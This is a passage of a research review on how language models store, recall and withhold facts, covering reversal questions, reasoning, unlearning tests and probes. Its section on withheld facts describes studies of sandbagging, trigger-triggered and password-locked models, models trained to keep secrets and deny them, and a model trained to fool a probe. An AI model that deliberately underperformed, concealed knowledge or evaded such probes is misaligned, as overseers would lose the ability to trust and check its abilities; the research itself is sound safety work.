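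The answer options can also make one direction easier. WikiProfile's example concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The reversed question asks which band Paterson formed with the three people from Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again", which anyone can rule out from the question alone. The wrong options for the direct question are all people's names that don't appear in the question. If such giveaways are common, they could explain why nine models did better on the reversed versions.

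Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, raise a more basic doubt. They trained models to fill in hidden words, which largely removes the reversal curse. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large then answered 86 percent of the reversed questions and Gemma 3 4B answered 45 percent. Accuracy fell to zero when they never hid the first item in a sentence, so that the model never had to predict it from the rest.

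Even in the cured models, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seem to have stored the two directions as separate entries. This was a small study of invented facts, and a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. But if the result holds more generally, some failures on reversed questions are encoding failures, because the model never stored the entry it needs.

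WikiProfile can't detect this, since both of its encoding tests follow the order of the article. If a model completes the passage about Oasis, any failure to get from the Boardwalk to Oasis counts by definition as a failure of recall. The facts are on Wikipedia, and many of them probably appear elsewhere in the opposite order, which would explain why GPT-5 loses only nine points where GPT-3 lost almost everything. WikiProfile does show that a wrong answer to a reversed question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact altogether. The model may answer correctly if it is given some candidates.

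### Hidden knowledge that depends on the context

Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the facts probing studies find only in a model's hidden states may be facts the model would write in a more suitable context. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, but always with the same wording and no surrounding text. An answer that never appears in those samples might appear immediately after half a paragraph from Wikipedia. A fact would then be hidden only relative to a particular prompt, and the gap between probe and output would depend on which prompts researchers try.

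This is plausible, but WikiProfile used no probes and the probing study used no passages, so the two methods have not yet been combined. A study could take the questions for which the probe ranked the answers perfectly but the model never wrote a correct one, add the relevant passages, and count how many the model then answers correctly. The passages would again need a control for guessing.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also supports this general view. It used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers, and reports that this made direct recall of those answers reliable without adding new knowledge. The method depends on the model sometimes answering correctly, so it would have nothing to reward on a question where every sample is wrong.

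### Models released since

The August 2026 summary still covers the same 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models. Fully profiling another frontier model would cost only about $500.

The closest evidence for later models comes from Davidson and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The model could usually produce and verify widely reported recent facts. It often verified older or less reported facts that it could not produce, and it could neither produce nor verify the most obscure ones. Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve the answers, unlike in WikiProfile, where thinking helped.

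On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones, an average of 84 percent. The 34-point difference overstates the gap, because guessing would get half of the verdicts right but almost none of the scores. With the same correction for guessing as for the first-token cues, the model recognises about 68 percent of the scores, which reduces the gap to 18 points. Each figure has a margin of error of several points.

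Some of that recognition may rest on loose associations. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models which song held a given place in the American charts in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random wrong song from the top ten than one that had held the same place a week earlier or later. The models had evidently stored something about the song and its place in the chart, but not always the exact week.

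Newer models still make confident errors about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) asked three of them for facts about the Donald L. Conner House, a building with its own Wikipedia page. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 made five statements but included none of these facts. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location. This is a single example from a trial run, and we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 had stored the correct architect without something like the passage test.

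## Why thinking before answering brings back simple facts

A model needs only one fact, and no reasoning, to say where Oasis played their first show, yet models answer such questions better if they first write some intermediate text. On WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They recovered a much smaller share of the facts they had not encoded, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives as 5 to 15 percent in one place and 5 to 20 percent in another. This smaller share is based on few facts, since Gemini-3-Pro, for example, failed to encode only about 40 in the whole benchmark, but the difference is too large to be explained by the small sample.

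### Luck, inference or recall

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that at least one of several attempts is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for instance that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored fact.

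If thinking only made a model's guesses more varied, the model might get more questions right occasionally, by luck, but not consistently. The researchers therefore estimated how many questions a model would get right in at least one of eight attempts, in at least two, and so on up to all eight. In six models trained to think, thinking raised the figure at every level, which more varied guessing can't do. The larger Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only asked to reason step by step, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, as expected from luck.

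The profiles in the previous section show the same divide. Thinking recovered 64 percent of the encoded facts that GPT-5 could not recall directly, but only 34 percent for GPT-4.1 and 21 percent for Gemma 3 27B, neither of which has a built-in thinking mode. Training a model to think may explain the difference, although these models differ in many other ways.

Inference is harder to rule out. It draws on other facts, so it should work even when the model never stored the target fact. But a model that never stored where an obscure band first played has probably stored little else about the band, so inference would fail too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that retrieval is the simpler explanation for a one-step fact.

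The scoring may also explain part of the contrast. A fact counts as recovered only if the model passes all four questions about it. A model that passed three of them and gave three right answers out of eight on the fourth would need only two more right answers. When the model failed both passage tests for a fact, that fact is usually further from counting as recovered.

The researchers also report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for the least popular pages and 11.3 points for the most popular, where it had much less room to improve. Thinking fixed about 55 percent of its recall failures on the rare facts and 73 percent on the popular ones. For GPT-5, thinking fixed around 70 percent of the failures on both direct and reversed questions, which cut the gap between the two from nine points to two.

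First-token cues offer some independent support. Sok and colleagues found that a cue corrected about 60 percent of the errors that thinking could also correct, and 27 to 34 percent of the errors that thinking could not. These two different kinds of help therefore tend to bring back the same facts, though perhaps only because both work best on easier questions.

### Measuring what a model can reach

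In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes these recoveries. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let the user switch thinking on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so a difference between them can't come from different stored facts. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from the same four EntityQuestions relations as *Inside-Out*.

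They wanted to know whether thinking only makes likely answers likelier or also produces answers that the model would otherwise hardly ever give. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct answers among 100, pass@1 is 2 percent and pass@10 is 19 percent.

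Pass@k stayed higher with thinking than without it as *k* grew, in all three models on both datasets, and the gap often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. If thinking only promoted answers that were already fairly likely, the two modes should have converged, because enough samples would find those answers anyway. A high pass@k can also reflect many different guesses, but accuracy on a single answer rose too.

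To summarise each comparison, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of *k* from 1 to 100, with weights proportional to *k*, so values above 50 carry about three quarters of the weight. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, gained the most by this measure, and the researchers take this as a sign that it has more hidden knowledge. But the same absolute gain is a larger relative improvement when the starting value is low, as with the relative gap in K, so the ranking is weak evidence of how much each model has stored.

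In their data, thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on other questions. This suggests that thinking doesn't work mainly by breaking problems into parts, since it would then help most on those questions. But about 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, so the comparison included few of the others and could have missed a moderate difference.

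### Filler text that helps

A model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, so any extra text gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

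Thinking mode itself might improve the model's answers, whatever the text contains. To check this, the researchers also ran the model in thinking mode with the filler sentence written only once. Longer filler did consistently better, which suggests that the extra computation helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

In one example, Gemini was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not carry out, and correctly answered 2018. Long filler text also led it to answer 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

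With its real thinking, the model answered 27.9 percent of questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped 25 and 39 questions for a later analysis. Even if the model had answered every dropped question correctly, the filler would account for about 60 percent of the gain from thinking on the first dataset and 75 percent on the second. A large part of the improvement in a single answer therefore does not require the thinking to have any content, though some of it may come from the change of mode. Real thinking has a clearer advantage when the model gets many attempts, because no length of filler fully matched it there.

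### Related facts as a prompt

The model's thinking often listed candidate answers or mentioned facts about the same topic, but rarely contained a chain of logic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts helped the model produce the answer. They call this factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They removed facts that only repeated the question and any statement that gave away the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave the list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with thinking switched off or as a replacement for its thinking. In both cases pass@k was considerably higher than with meaningless text of similar length. The list worked better as a replacement for thinking, and on EntityQuestions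 it matched full thinking with far less text.

The paper's example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla, and with meaningless context it named the seventh king. When given the facts from its own thinking, which listed the earlier kings but no longer identified the tenth, it correctly answered Birendra. The list also supplies the count of earlier kings, so this is not a typical one-step question.

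The lists could still leak the answer, because the researchers kept statements that mentioned it without linking it to the question. When they removed every fact that contained the answer, the benefit shrank, but the lists still clearly beat meaningless text. If the model had already settled on an answer while thinking, the remaining facts may still point to it without naming it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) offers some reassurance from a different setting, where deleting sentences such as "therefore the answer is C" from reasoning text hardly changed the accuracy of a model that read it.

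### When the related facts are wrong

False facts in a model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from 100 pieces of thinking per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact with a web search. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found them all correct. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when every fact in the thinking was correct and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

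Models state more false facts and give more wrong answers on hard questions, so these gaps overstate the effect of false facts. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on the same question when the model's thinking did and did not contain false facts. They plotted the two accuracies against each other and fitted a line, whose slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. This suggests a real but much smaller effect, part of which may be an artefact. Some of the accuracies came from as few as ten answers, and the resulting random error flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The average difference within questions would be easier to interpret. Showing that false facts cause wrong answers would also require inserting them deliberately.

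The researchers then estimated what a model would gain by using only the better thinking:

| Thinking used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only if it states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only if it states facts and all are correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last row is 3.4 and 2.9 points above the first. This is a simulation, and it needs a web search to check the facts, which could be used to look up the answer instead. The result is more useful as a hint for training, where developers could reward a model for recalling true facts before it answers.

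### Training models to reach their facts

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to think. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The tasks are mostly mathematics and programming, so the way of thinking that models learn may not suit recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found signs of this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points across four models that already think by default. It slightly lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

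Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA. The model thought and answered eight times per question. It earned a full reward for an exact match with the reference answer and half for a longer answer that contained it. As a comparison, they fine-tuned the original model on thinking that had led it to correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly without a step-by-step prompt:

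| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

All the gains from reinforcement learning are statistically significant except the one on SimpleQA. Extra words around the answer don't affect the scores, except on StrategyQA. If answers must match exactly, the gain on TriviaQA grows from 9.9 to 27.1 points, but much of that comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

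The training did not produce visibly better reasoning. The thinking grew only from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, it often named the right answer sooner. *Beyond Reasoning* shows that this kind of training helps even without thinking. The training raised the accuracy of three models with seven or eight billion parameters by about 27 percent in relative terms, again with no real gain on SimpleQA. On Natural Questions, the trained models correctly answered 6 to 13 percent of the questions for which 128 earlier samples had contained no right answer, although the training had included none of the test facts. The untrained models could usually produce the answers too when sampled 256 times per question.

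The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 samples. Training on these alone produced about 83 percent of the full gain, because the model sometimes answered correctly in later attempts and training could then reinforce those answers.

A model might still pick up new facts during training. To check for this, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in large text collections. They tested on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, but which the model had failed to give in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the test facts from zero to 10.1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts raised it to 0.96 percent. The gain can't come from having seen the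 test facts during this training. But the model still failed to give about nine in ten of the test facts, and frequent mentions in public text don't prove that Qwen had stored those facts.

### More thinking and more attempts

Thinking can also make a model more willing to answer, which raises accuracy without improving recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told most of their models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, with the last column calculated from the others:

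| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| | on | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

With thinking, GPT-5 answered more questions, and a much larger share of its answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost ten points in accuracy, mainly because it attempted more questions, and its answers were hardly more reliable. Thinking made Qwen3-8B more cautious but didn't give it more correct answers, perhaps because it had not stored many of these facts.

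Once thinking was on, making it longer did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the 14 models tested, and in some it produced more wrong answers. For example, GPT-OSS-20B was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI society (the reference answer is 1993). With little thinking, it replied that it didn't know. With more, it suggested 2005, wrote that it remembered seeing his name on that year's list, and answered 2005.

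Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Everything a model writes while thinking comes from its parameters, the question and chance, so thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact such as someone's birthday. It can only make better use of what the model learned in training. This argument holds whether the model retrieves a stored fact or infers it from others, so it doesn't show which of the two happens.

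### What a test without thinking measures

Testing a model without letting it think overstates how many known facts it would fail to recall if it could think. GPT-5, for example, has fewer recall failures on WikiProfile when it thinks before answering. Recall without thinking still matters when a model has to supply facts in the middle of a longer text, without stopping to think about each one.

Thinking might also help the model produce the answers in *Inside-Out* that the probe ranked first but the model never wrote. One could test this by asking those questions again with thinking switched on. Qwen3-32B would be a good model to try because both *Inside-Out* and *Thinking to Recall* tested it.

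Such a test would also have to check that the model doesn't reason in its visible output when thinking mode is off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often do this, most of all on open-ended questions. If it happens in a baseline, the baseline will already include some of the recovered facts, and the test will underestimate the benefit of thinking.

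## Facts a model was trained to withhold or forget

When a model gets a question wrong and a probe picks the right answer, researchers usually can't verify that the probe has found a stored fact. They can verify it if they start with questions the model answers correctly and then make it stop giving those answers. One way is to tell or train the model to answer wrongly, which is called sandbagging when the model deliberately does badly on a test. Another is to train the model to use some information while denying that it knows it. A model that withholds an answer still contains it, so a good test should find it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a fact. If it works, the test should find nothing, but researchers disagree about how often it works.

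### The true answer among decoys

Forensic psychologists use the Concealed Information Test to find out whether a suspect recognises a detail of a crime. If the thief took a ring, the examiner might name a ring, a watch, a necklace and a camera, and measure the suspect's physical reaction to each. A stronger reaction to the ring suggests recognition, whatever the suspect says.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this idea in a method called the Probe of Internal Recognition. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question, with the wrong options serving as decoys, and the method records the hidden state at the last token of each option. It then finds a direction much as Armstrong and colleagues did, by averaging the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong options, but it uses only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason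 to hide anything. For a new question, the method takes the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs neither an honest copy of the model nor a collection of statements labelled true or false. This version still needs an answer key to identify the questions the model knows, but ten known questions worked about as well as 160. Another version doesn't use the key to find a direction, and instead takes the one along which each question's answer options differ most. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it reached an accuracy of 0.812, compared with 0.825 for the version with the key, though labels still helped to choose among several candidate directions.

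### Hidden answers and unknown ones

The table shows the probe's balanced accuracy at picking the correct option. Guessing would give 0.25. The first row covers eight models from five families, and the other rows cover versions of Gemma 2 9B.

| What researchers did to the model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Told it to answer wrongly | 0.70–0.87 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Trained it to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared | 0.85 | 0.30 |
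| Trained it to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Locked its abilities behind a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Disrupted its processing of certain topics ("circuit-breaking") | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Unlearning with a method called RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.85 to 0.93 for all the forms of concealment, but the figure for the model that imitated a weaker one was well below 0.85.

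The wording of the options does not explain these results. Using a direction taken from the original Gemma, the probe found 82 percent of the answers that the trigger-trained version hid, while a classifier that used only the text found 30 percent. Adding the direction to the hidden states at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions, so the model's choice depends at least partly on what the probe measures.

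The output also contains signs of concealment. For the password-locked model, the probe separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUC of 0.89, and signals from the output alone reached 0.85. The probe's advantage was larger for confident lies. In a test that compared lies with honest answers, the AUC of the output signals fell from 0.99 for the least confident lies to 0.68 for the most confident, while the probe stayed near 0.95.

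The last column of the table covers questions that the model could not reliably answer even when it had no reason to hide anything. The probe did only slightly better than guessing on these questions. It probably detects the option the model would choose if it answered honestly, which is useful for finding sandbagging. After an honest mistake, however, it would point to the same wrong option as the output. This agrees with the earlier finding that hidden states add little to a model's choice among lettered options.

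The probe did find extra information on TriviaQA questions without options, where it chose among the model's own sampled answers. When an honest model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe chose a right one 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a method based on agreement between the samples and 42 percent for random choice. As in the experiment by Orgad and colleagues with 30 answers, these are questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

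### A low reading after unlearning

RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, disturbs a model's hidden states on the topics it is meant to forget. It lowered the probe's accuracy on Gemma from 0.85 to 0.39, close to its accuracy on unknown questions. On an unlearned version of Qwen2.5-7B made by other researchers, accuracy on biology questions fell from 0.85 to 0.36. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model against the unwanted answers, lowered it to 0.38. On Zephyr 7B, the two methods lowered it from 0.91 to only 0.46 and 0.51. RMU was also imprecise. When Dingeto used it to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy on biology fell from 0.91 to 0.68.

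Dingeto concludes that the probe distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot. Dingeto counts a fact as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if further training could. But RMU changes the hidden states that the probe depends on, so the reading would probably be low even if the fact were still in the parameters.

For example, in the same paper Dingeto trained a model to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present and to keep the probe's accuracy low. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.34, about the same as for questions whose answers the model didn't know, and more flexible probes did no better. Yet the model answered 71 percent of questions correctly with the trigger. Without it, the model was right only 11 percent of the time, well below guessing, so it must have worked out many of the answers in order to avoid them.

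The probe's accuracy can also be low for technical reasons. On Gemma 3 it was 0.39 until Dingeto rescaled a few very large numbers in the hidden states, which raised it to 0.74. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the answers, though high accuracy is still good evidence that it has them.

### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has fully removed this date, the model's weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true year were 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

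I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This is impractical to measure directly, so they ran an indirect test. They put Llama 3 8B through unlearning on a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, so that retraining would not teach the model the answers to the test. They then computed

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

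For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with each of the three main methods tested, including RMU. This rate is the model's score after recovery divided by its original score, and both scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 61.6 percent. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores gives a recovery rate of (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81 percent.

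Deeb and Roger also checked the test on facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35 percent after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

RMU therefore appears to erase facts when tested with Dingeto's probe, but not in this retraining test. The two results are compatible if RMU leaves facts in the weights but keeps them from reaching the hidden states in a usable form. Deeb and Roger had already noted that probes do poorly on RMU models from which people can still extract the information.

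### Whether retraining teaches the answers

Retraining may help a model guess facts it never stored. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5 on questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Phi-1.5 is older than the benchmark these questions come from, so it can't have known about any of the invented authors, but its accuracy on the second group rose significantly. The questions evidently had regularities that made the answers easier to guess.

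Deeb and Roger's birthday dataset avoids this problem, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31 percent after the same retraining. But two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent on this dataset, little more than guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. Their strongest evidence of hidden facts therefore comes from the original training data, where they can't compare against a model that hasn't seen the facts. Still, regularities would have to be very strong to restore nearly all of the accuracy on those facts.

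The retraining data also affect what a recovery proves. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained a model with one pass over the texts it had been trained to forget. Its accuracy on those texts rose to about 77 percent, close to the original 79 percent. The model quickly returned to its earlier behaviour, but the retraining supplied the missing information, so the recovery alone does not show that the model still held it. Recovery was slower when the model was retrained on other texts.

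### Comparing with a model that never saw the facts

A model trained from scratch without the facts gives a better baseline. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, used one to study repeated sampling. They applied the same formula as pass@k to a small Llama model and questions about invented authors, measuring the chance that at least one of *k* answers reveals the fact:

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
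|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |

A model that never saw the facts reaches 62.2 percent by guessing, so the unlearned model's 74.5 percent greatly overstates how much it still knows. Its lead over the model that never saw the facts is 31 percent as large as the original model's lead with one answer per question, and 47 percent as large with 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposes knowledge that a single answer misses.

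*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that probes need the same baseline, and compares each layer of an unlearned model with several models retrained without the data. A score above theirs suggests hidden information, while one far below suggests that unlearning went further than leaving the facts out of training would have. In *Leak@k*, a new unlearning method reduced the figure for 128 answers to 4.1 percent.

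Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for forgotten content in models' hidden states. At each layer, they trained a decoder to turn hidden states into text, using 80 percent of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, the model answered 2004 after unlearning, but a decoder on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders also recovered substantial content from a model unlearned with RMU, on which linear multiple-choice probes had scored low. This is the most direct evidence that a low score from a linear probe does not prove erasure.

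However, some of what the decoders recover may be guesswork. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so the training questions may reveal much about the test questions. The table above shows how well a model can guess facts about such authors without having seen them.

The wording of a question matters here too. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models on new paraphrases of facts. Between 77 and 87 percent of the models made with methods like NPO still showed signs of the facts, because the training had suppressed only the wordings used in it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps often recovered more than direct questions did.

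More lasting removal seems possible. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) found that common unlearning methods and later retraining change many of the same directions in a model's internal states, so retraining easily undoes the effect. They designed a method that mostly avoids those directions. After retraining on related material, the reduction in the probability of held-out answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with earlier methods. They tested the method on knowledge from the models' original training because testing on facts added later can make removal look more robust than it is.

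### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret without disclosing it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and the third adapted its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. Separate tests confirmed that the models could use their secrets. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secrets.

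When the models were asked directly, the best methods let the auditor identify the instruction or the gender more than 90 percent of the time. Nearly every method failed on the secret word. The most successful methods used only the models' text, while readings of their internal states helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, which leaves little for an internal reading to detect. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, internal readings clearly helped in most cases.

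*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to censor certain political topics, rather than models that researchers trained to withhold facts for an experiment. Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they have learned at least some of the facts. They also identified their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. But the reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, so Qwen3 may not have learned some of the facts it never mentions.

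### How withholding differs from failed recall

These experiments show that a linear probe can find an answer that a model certainly has, and that retraining can restore facts left intact in its weights. They do not show that these methods work equally well on ordinary recall failures. The concealment tests usually use facts that the model gives reliably when it is honest. For its main detector, Dingeto's study counted a question as known only if the model still answered correctly when the answer options were rotated. A fact that a model ordinarily fails to recall, such as the maker of an obscure bus, may be stored much more weakly.

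The internal process may differ too. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer has to compute it first, so a probe has something to detect, but a model that fails to recall a fact may never compute it. Its internal state could be more like that of the secret-keeping models that refused without retrieving their secrets. If so, the concealment tests would overstate how often a probe can find a forgotten name.

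Artificial training can also make a secret unusually easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models without unrelated conversations, and reading the secret word from the models' internals worked unrealistically well. They later added at least ten times as many unrelated examples. They still caution that secrets that arise in more complex training may be spread more widely through a model.

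When a model is instructed to lie, its false answer may not conceal anything it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives evidence that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe.

A model that improves after being trained to answer correctly was not necessarily withholding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a small amount of this training restored the full performance of models that had been trained to do badly, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

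## What answers can show about what a model has learned

Most people who want to find out what a model has learned can only look at its answers. A correct answer that is hard to guess is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that it has not.

Suppose a model encodes 95 percent of 10,000 facts, meaning it can complete passages that state them, and recalls 65 percent of those when asked directly. These are roughly GPT-5's figures on WikiProfile. Suppose it also guesses the right answer for 1 percent of the facts it does not encode. It then gives 6,175 correct answers about encoded facts and five about facts it does not encode, so a correct answer makes it almost certain that the model encodes the fact. But 3,325 of its 3,820 wrong answers are also about encoded facts, so a wrong answer lowers the chance that the model encodes the fact only from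 95 to 87 percent.

Gemma 3 1B encodes 14 percent of the WikiProfile facts and directly recalls about 6 percent of those. Assuming the same guessing rate, a wrong answer lowers the chance that it encodes the fact from 14 to 13 percent. Most of its wrong answers are about facts it lacks, but we could predict that without seeing the answers, because it lacks 86 percent of all the facts.

A correct answer is weaker evidence when it is easy to guess. With four options, a model without the fact is right a quarter of the time, so a correct choice multiplies the odds that a model has the fact by at most four. Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely, so one success among many samples should be compared with the results of a model that never saw the fact, like the one used to evaluate unlearning.

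### What a thousand failures rule out

Sampling many answers makes failure more informative. If each sample has a probability *p* of being correct, the probability that *n* independent samples are all wrong is

P(no correct answer) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model had more than about a 0.3 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each sample, more than 95 percent of tests with 1,000 samples would produce at least one correct answer. A test that produces none therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance per sample is at most about 0.3 percent. With eight samples, the number WikiProfile uses for each question, the limit is 31 percent. With one sample, it is 95 percent, so a single wrong answer rules out almost nothing.

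A small chance can still matter when many people use a model:

| Chance per sample | Tests of 1,000 samples that miss the answer | Expected appearances in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.03% | 74% | 300 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 10 |

About three quarters of the tests would miss an answer that the model gives 0.03 percent of the time, but the model would give that answer about 300 times in a million uses.

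The table assumes that everyone asks the same question in the same words, with the same settings. Real users phrase their questions differently, and some phrasings work much better than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem for harmful instructions. They note that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query *i* has a probability pᵢ of producing the harmful output, the chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is

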